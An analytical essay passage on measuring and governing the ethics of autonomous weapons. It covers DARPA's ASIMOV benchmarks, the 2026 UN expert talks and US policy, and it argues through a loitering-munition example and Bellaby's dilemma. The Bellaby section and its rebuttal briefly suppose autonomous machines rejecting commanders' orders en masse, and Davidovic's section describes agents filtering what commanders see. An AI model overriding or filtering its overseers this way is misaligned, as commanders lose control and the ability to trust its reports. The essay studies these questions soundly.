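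DARPA wanted each benchmark to cover 80% of its scenarios in the first year and 95% in the second. It also set targets of 68% and then 95% for repeatability, meaning that small changes to a scenario should not alter the score. High repeatability would be useful when the change is from a camera image to a radar image, but some small changes should alter the score. For example, whether a girl is carrying a radio may determine whether she has lost her legal protection. The document's example also counts identical scores rather than correct ones, so a benchmark that gave every scenario the same wrong score would have perfect repeatability.

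### Seven contractors and a graph of the commander's intent

In December 2024 DARPA named the seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. Arizona State University shares in the Australian university's work, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab all make weapons. When The New Republic asked Peter Asaro, a philosopher who works on robot arms control, whether he worried that arms companies might set the ethical terms for their own products, he replied that they do so anyway.

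CoVar has an $8 million contract, according to Military Aerospace's *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing to*, and is building a system called GEARS. GEARS represents each scenario and what the commander wants as a knowledge graph, a network of items joined by labelled links. One link might record that a convoy is 100 metres from a hospital, and another that the commander wants the convoy destroyed before dark. GEARS is then supposed to calculate an "ethical challenge rating" from the graph, according to Space Daily. A simulator from another company, Duality AI, can turn the same graph into a scene for testing.

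CoVar's chief technology officer called this "a new mathematics of ethics" in RoboticsTomorrow's *Duality AI Partners with CoVar on DARPA Program to Define Ethical Standards* (2025). The phrase overstates what is a sensible way of keeping records. A graph lets people check which facts went into a rating, which they can't do with a language model's training. But the graph doesn't establish how much each fact should count, and a child's age won't affect the rating if nobody has put it in the graph.

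DARPA planned two 12-month phases for ASIMOV, the second optional, so the work would end around late 2026 if it kept to the schedule. In January 2026 the agency's page on the programme still described only its aims. *REBAR* (2026), short for Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness, may be a result of the programme, since DARPA funded it and its name uses ASIMOV's vocabulary.

The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said that those running it did not know whether what they were attempting was even possible. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. This is a reasonable defence of the research, provided that the failures are published along with the scores.

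### The values inside a score

The New Republic's main objection to ASIMOV is that somebody has to decide whose ethics it measures. A score can hide that decision. Suppose testers mark two weapons out of 100 for protecting civilians and for carrying out the commander's intent. Weapon A gets 90 and 50, and weapon B gets 65 and 85. If both marks count equally, B wins by 75 to 70. If protecting civilians counts twice as much, A wins by about 77 to 72. Only the weights have changed, but an official who saw just the final scores would not know that the result depended on the weights.

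DARPA's design avoids part of this problem by reporting a separate level for each of the five principles. But each level still combines many measurements, and someone has to decide how to weight them. DARPA asked bidders to discuss the weights in detail, so reviewers could at least debate them.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes that a weapon could derive such weights itself. The weapon would simulate a scenario with different levels of proportionality and of protection for its own side's forces, calculate the weights from the results, and then decide whether to fire. This would stop a designer from setting the weights to suit a favoured weapon, but the weights would not be neutral, because whoever chose the formula would still have decided what makes one consideration count for more than another. Simulated battles can be used to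 measure how often protecting soldiers conflicts with sparing civilians, but not to determine how much risk the soldiers ought to accept.

ASIMOV also aims for what DARPA calls compactness, which could make other choices hard to see. In the second phase, contractors must find the smallest set of inputs that keeps 90% of the benchmark's original coverage. A benchmark that needed 40 inputs instead of 100 would take less work to use. But the easiest inputs to drop are those that matter in only a few scenarios, and the age of someone carrying a radio may be one such input.

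### Agents that choose what the commander sees

A language model becomes an agent when engineers connect it to tools and let it plan and carry out a series of actions. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that some of these agents are unfit for lethal operations even if a person approves every strike. She is concerned with managing the battle as a whole and with the early steps of the kill chain (the process from finding a target to attacking it), in which software combines reports from many sensors.

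She imagines a commander who tells an agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks it to find out which. The agent decides which cameras to trust, whether to send another drone and when it is sure enough to answer. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For human judgement to count in a strike, it must form part of the explanation of why that strike happened.
2. Which target an army hits depends largely on how someone has selected and interpreted the data.
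3. An agent of this kind does the selecting and interpreting. It breaks the commander's order into smaller goals, changes them as it learns more, and decides when to consult a person.
4. The commander's judgement therefore no longer explains the result in any meaningful way, even if he gives the final approval.

Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer has left out the video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but what the officer withheld explains the mistake. The comparison is persuasive when a commander sees only the agent's summary. It also fits the Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. But Lavender was not reported to be an agent of this kind, which suggests that a lack of time and information can prevent a person from exercising judgement even when no such agent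 is involved. A commander with ten minutes and the original video might exercise more judgement over an agent's proposal than those officers did over a name on a list.

It is unclear how much armies already use such agents. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Anduril's battle-management system, Lattice, has a language model at its core. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promises to develop agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

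One might object that generals have always relied on staff who decide which reports to trust and what to pass on. Davidovic could answer that the staff are people, so human judgement still explains the strike, and an investigator can question them. This is a good answer if the purpose of human judgement is to hold someone responsible. If the purpose is to protect civilians, it matters more whether the agent or the staff make fewer mistakes. Davidovic expects agents to reconcile conflicting reports better than older software does. The models in WARBENCH did this badly, though unlike her agents, they could not send a drone for another look.

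The best reply to her is that a commander can exercise judgement in advance. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", in which commanders decide what an autonomous system will and will not do. They would work through hypothetical cases in simulations, such as whether an autonomous vessel should go to the aid of a stranded ship, and have time to reflect on the outcomes.

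Davidovic considers a similar objection, that judgement during design and testing might be enough. She answers that an agent's changing goals and memory put too much distance between what people intended and what happens. This is convincing for a broad order such as "maintain air superiority", which an agent could carry out in many ways, but much less so for a specific prohibition. If a commander forbids attacks within 300 metres of a clinic and ordinary code enforces the ban, his decision explains why the clinic is not attacked. Davidovic herself recommends that parts of an agent's controls should not depend on a language model's interpretation, though she thinks an outright ban on these agents is unrealistic.

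A directive of this kind would explain only why the agent did not attack certain targets. If the agent identifies the wrong truck a kilometre from the clinic and the hostage dies in the strike, the commander's ban does not explain why the agent chose that truck.

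## What the UN talks and US policy require of autonomous weapons

A commander who forbids an autonomous weapon to attack near a clinic makes one decision in advance and leaves others to the weapon. States have argued for more than ten years about how much else a person must decide beforehand. These talks take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties work by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

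### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The treaty's group of governmental experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of talks. The report sets out "elements" for an instrument but leaves open whether that instrument will be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said they describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirm that the law of war applies to it. He said they also require control and human judgement so that forces comply with that law, call for measures to reduce risk throughout the weapon's life, and deal with responsibility for its use.

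The description is broad. In a session that the United Nations transcribed on 4 September, the chair explained that it depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its designers intended. A weapon falls outside the description if soldiers send it to attack a particular formation of tanks they have picked out, but inside it if they send it to attack any tank in an area, because the weapon then determines which tank to attack.

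The requirement of control and human judgement can be met without a person approving every attack. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise both "directly or indirectly". Türkiye put on record that it did not read the text as demanding constant direct control, and that a weapon may act by itself within mission parameters a person has authorised. On this reading, a commander can make all her judgements when she sets the parameters, so her judgement depends heavily on what she can foresee at that point.

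Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France listed further gaps, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. The second gap matters most for a machine that adapts. The draft of December 2025 had said only that a weapon should not "significantly" modify its parameters without a person's involvement. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in a January consultation found the draft's language on machine learning worrying.

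### Predictability in, then out

Some participants in the consultation also complained that the December draft omitted earlier language on predictability and reliability. By July the chair had restored the language. According to the ICRC, the July draft required a weapon to identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way, and to be traceable and explainable. The final report contains none of these four terms. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but does not say who asked for these terms to be removed.

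In the United Nations' transcript of the 3 September session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair acknowledged that some delegations objected to terms in one paragraph because the law of war does not define them and states interpret them differently. He did not name the terms, but he probably meant these.

The adopted text requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is slightly weaker than an earlier version, which required states to ensure that people actually understood them. The chair changed it because understanding is hard to guarantee. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, argued that understanding a weapon's effects depends on the weapon being predictable and reliable. That is true of understanding what it will do on a particular day. But people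 understand how a landmine works without being able to predict its effects on a given day, so a weapon with unpredictable effects could still meet the requirement.

The legal duty behind the removed terms still applies. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, and Human Rights Watch says the final text still restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. But states lost more specific wording that engineers could have used to decide what to test.

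Limits on targets, time and place also became weaker during the talks. The group's 2023 report listed limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of an operation as ways to comply with the law, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Earlier versions of the new text would have let autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, but the July draft dropped this limit. The chair's summary of the final text mentioned no fixed limit on hours, area or kind of target, so those choices probably remain with the forces that use the weapon.

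Negotiators also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to the law of war and deleted a reference to ethical considerations. The snipers spared the girl with the goats for a moral rather than a legal reason, so the agreed elements don't cover that reason.

### Two more years

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for the review conference they hold every five years. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within one year. By September, 70 parties to the treaty, a majority, had backed negotiations, and in October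 163 states called for them at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee.

Anews reported that the conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to a Swiss broadcaster cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed on "develop".

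In September, several states had asked for less than a mandate to negotiate a treaty. India wanted more time to deliberate and compare national practice. Türkiye opposed treating the group's work as a step towards binding rules. The United States asked for more meetings each year, with subgroups on particular legal and technical issues. Austria had already argued against such proposals, saying that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing.

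The choice of verb may matter little, since diplomats can draft an entire treaty while "developing" an instrument. The need for consensus is a greater obstacle. It will still apply when the two years are over, so the states that opposed binding rules in November will be able to block them.

### What the ICRC wants to prohibit

The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. In its August working paper, it proposed a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target description represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which neither the United States nor Russia has joined.

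The ICRC has three reasons for singling out weapons that target people. First, it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender. Second, police forces might acquire them, and human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups or criminals could obtain and misuse them.

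The first reason depends on the present limits of machine perception, so a far better sensor would weaken it. The other two would still apply, and the risk of misuse might even grow, because a weapon that recognises people accurately is more useful to a criminal who wants to kill a particular person. The ban would not protect everyone. The proposed text would allow a weapon to attack a tank and kill its crew, because the tank, not the people inside it, triggers the attack.

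### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy on these weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what level is appropriate. US officials have said that the level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement does not require manual control. At the UN talks, the United States also argued that the law of war contains no requirement of human control as such. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Britain accepted this but replied that forces can't ensure compliance with the law without human control.

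The 2023 directive also requires testers to show that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. If learning changes how the weapon operates, it must go through testing again. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but some supervised defences that attack only objects, such as incoming missiles, are exempt.

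These provisions require much of what campaigners mean by predictability, even though the United States helped to weaken the UN text. A government can set a standard for itself while refusing to let other states hold it to one, but that makes the standard easier to change. The Pentagon can alter the directive without other countries' agreement, though a law passed in 2023 requires it to tell Congress within 30 days. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

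Testing protects people only if someone acts on the results. Long before the Patriot system shot down the Tornado, tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft.

### Why a commander has to foresee the effects

The law requires a commander to judge before an attack whether the civilian harm she expects would be excessive. If she guides a bomb to one building, she can consider that building and the people near it. If she releases a weapon that will find its own target, she has to judge every attack it might reasonably make, anywhere and at any time within the limits she has set. If a reasonable commander could not foresee roughly what those attacks would be and whom they might harm, she would have no basis for calling them proportionate.

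Engineers might let a weapon weigh consequences and adapt after launch, because conditions change and the commander's information goes out of date. But the more freely the weapon can revise its targets or the harm it will accept, the less the commander's earlier judgement covers what it does. An ability meant to make each attack more ethical may therefore weaken the human judgement that made the release lawful.

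The difficulty doesn't apply equally to every kind of adaptation. If a weapon can only call off attacks the commander has approved, she can't be sure whether it will fire, but she has considered every attack it makes. A weapon that can add targets, extend its search or accept more harm than she allowed for may make an attack that nobody judged. Proportionality concerns harm, so a commander can reasonably accept more uncertainty about whether a weapon will fire in return for less uncertainty about how many civilians it might kill.

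### Six hours over an industrial estate

A hypothetical commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher somewhere on an industrial estate. She has a loitering weapon, a drone that carries a warhead, circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. She can let it search for up to six hours. The estate is empty at launch, but people from a nearby town may take shelter there if the town comes under fire.

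Suppose civilians have a 10% chance of arriving at the start of each hour and stay once they come. The weapon is equally likely to find the launcher in any of the six hours, and a strike with civilians present would kill ten of them. The chance that a strike would hit civilians rises from 10% in the first hour to 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, in the sixth. The average over the six hours is about 30%, so the commander should expect about three civilian deaths, even though she can see nobody on the estate.

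She could instead release the weapon for one hour at a time and renew its permission only if new pictures show that the estate is still empty. Or she could rely on onboard software to check for civilians before the weapon dives. Suppose this software recognises civilians 80% of the time and wrongly calls off 10% of strikes when nobody is there.

| Method of release | Chance of a strike with no civilians present | Chance of a strike with civilians present | Expected civilian deaths |
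|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours, no check | 70% | 30% | 3.0 |
| One hour at a time | 70% | 8% | 0.8 |
| Six hours, with software check | 63% | 6% | 0.6 |
| One hour at a time, with software check | 63% | 2% | 0.2 |

The hourly limit saves most of the civilians without preventing any strikes on an empty estate, because the commander withholds permission only after people have arrived. The software prevents slightly more deaths, but only while it works as well as expected. If smoke reduces its detection rate to 50%, the expected deaths rise from 0.6 to 1.5, and the commander may not know that the rate has fallen.

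The limit also partly makes up for what she doesn't know. She may have no idea whether the chance of civilians arriving is 1% or 40% an hour. For a six-hour release, expected deaths could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 7.6, so she could hardly say whether the attack was proportionate. Hourly renewal narrows the range to between 0.1 and 1.6, which makes the weapon's effects much easier to predict even though it is no better at recognising people.

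These figures favour the limit because they are calculated as if she always gets clear pictures and the radio link always works. If the enemy jams the link, the weapon has to stop after an hour and she may lose the launcher. With a six-hour weapon that has no link, she could not cancel the attack if she learned in the third hour that families had arrived, even though Article 57 would require her to.

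Suppose now that the weapon itself may weigh consequences. In the fourth hour it finds the launcher with ten civilians beside it, estimates that the rockets would kill fifteen people, and attacks. An act consequentialist might approve. But the commander considered a strike on an estate that would probably be empty, and nobody decided that ten deaths would be acceptable. She could have made that decision at launch by setting a maximum number of civilian deaths and a value for destroying the launcher. The weapon would then apply her judgement, though with an estimate she could not check.

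### Bellaby's dilemma

In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (2021), Ross Bellaby, who teaches politics at the University of Sheffield, distinguishes a machine that acts autonomously from one that has autonomy, and argues that neither would be fit to replace a person. A machine that acts autonomously works without supervision but within the limits of its programming. It is not a moral agent, so the people who built and use it remain responsible for what it does. If it has learned its behaviour, they may be responsible for killings they could neither control nor reasonably predict. A machine with autonomy could reflect on its instructions and reject them, so it could be responsible for its own choices, but no army could rely on it.

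Bellaby accepts that a weapon without moral agency could carry out ethically justified decisions, but he objects that people would answer for behaviour they can't foresee. He argues that a weapon with moral agency would also be unpredictable. Both halves of his argument therefore depend on unpredictability, so a weapon avoids the dilemma if it has no moral agency and people can foresee its effects well enough.

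The hourly release over the estate may be an example. The weapon makes no moral judgement about the launcher, and the commander can fairly accept responsibility for a strike because she knows roughly what the weapon could do. Bellaby sets aside systems such as Iron Dome, which he calls automatic rather than autonomous because they respond to a simple stimulus. But under the definition most states use, these can be autonomous weapons too, so his argument does not apply to many existing weapons.

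It is much stronger against the "signature strikes" he discusses, in which attackers target people whose behaviour fits a pattern they associate with militants, without knowing who those people are. If a drone selected the targets by itself, its commander could know the pattern and still have little idea whom it would fit. Shortening the drone's flight would help only a little, since a farmer could match the pattern in the first ten minutes.

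The other half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Officers rely on soldiers every day, even though soldiers can reflect on orders and refuse them. An agent with settled values may be highly predictable, as Scharre's team was when none of its members considered shooting the girl. Bellaby would reply that designers can't guarantee a machine's agreement without restricting its autonomy. Armies can't guarantee soldiers' agreement either, but they have long experience of how people behave, and they can train, question and punish them. They would have no such experience with a new kind of agent, and thousands of copies of it might refuse the same order at once, or agree to one that every soldier would refuse.

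Some machines fall between Bellaby's two types. A trained network could recognise that an attack would be cruel without being able to reject its commander's aims. Its users would need tests to show how often it was wrong and under what conditions, because the concept of autonomy cannot settle that.

### Flexibility for states and limits for weapons

Governments that oppose new restrictions have a reasonable case. Russia holds that existing law covers these weapons, that autonomy could reduce the harm of attacks, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. India argues that technology is changing quickly, that states face different threats, and that rules should not stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research. Requiring a person to approve each strike might suit a drone over a village, but if the same rule applied to a ship's missile defences, waiting for approval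 might kill the crew. Any definition of "adequate" control would have to allow for both cases.

This is a good argument against requiring the same amount of control everywhere, but a poor one for having no specific limits, because states can write different limits for different uses. For example, they could allow long operation against incoming missiles in open sea, but require short releases and a working communications link near a town. States also interpret "predictable" differently, but this is not a decisive objection, because they disagree about "excessive" too, and the law has used that word since 1977.

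Limits on use can replace much of the moral reasoning that a machine would otherwise need. A weapon that attacks only radars in an empty stretch of desert doesn't have to recognise surrender, judge a child's intentions or decide how many bystander deaths a target justifies, because people have sent it where those questions don't arise. However, the weapon won't attack some lawful targets, such as a radar just outside its area.

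Limits on an autonomous weapon's hours, area and type of target are least useful where fighters and civilians live together. Restricting the hours or area doesn't reliably exclude civilians from a village, and restricting targets to objects that are military by nature rules out attacking fighters on foot. An army that wants to use the weapon there must either trust it to judge who is a fighter or accept the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons against people. The ban could lead to more civilian deaths in a particular battle if the army shells the village instead. Russia's claim that autonomy can reduce harm is strongest in such a case, but it depends on the weapon telling fighters from villagers more reliably than the ICRC thinks possible.
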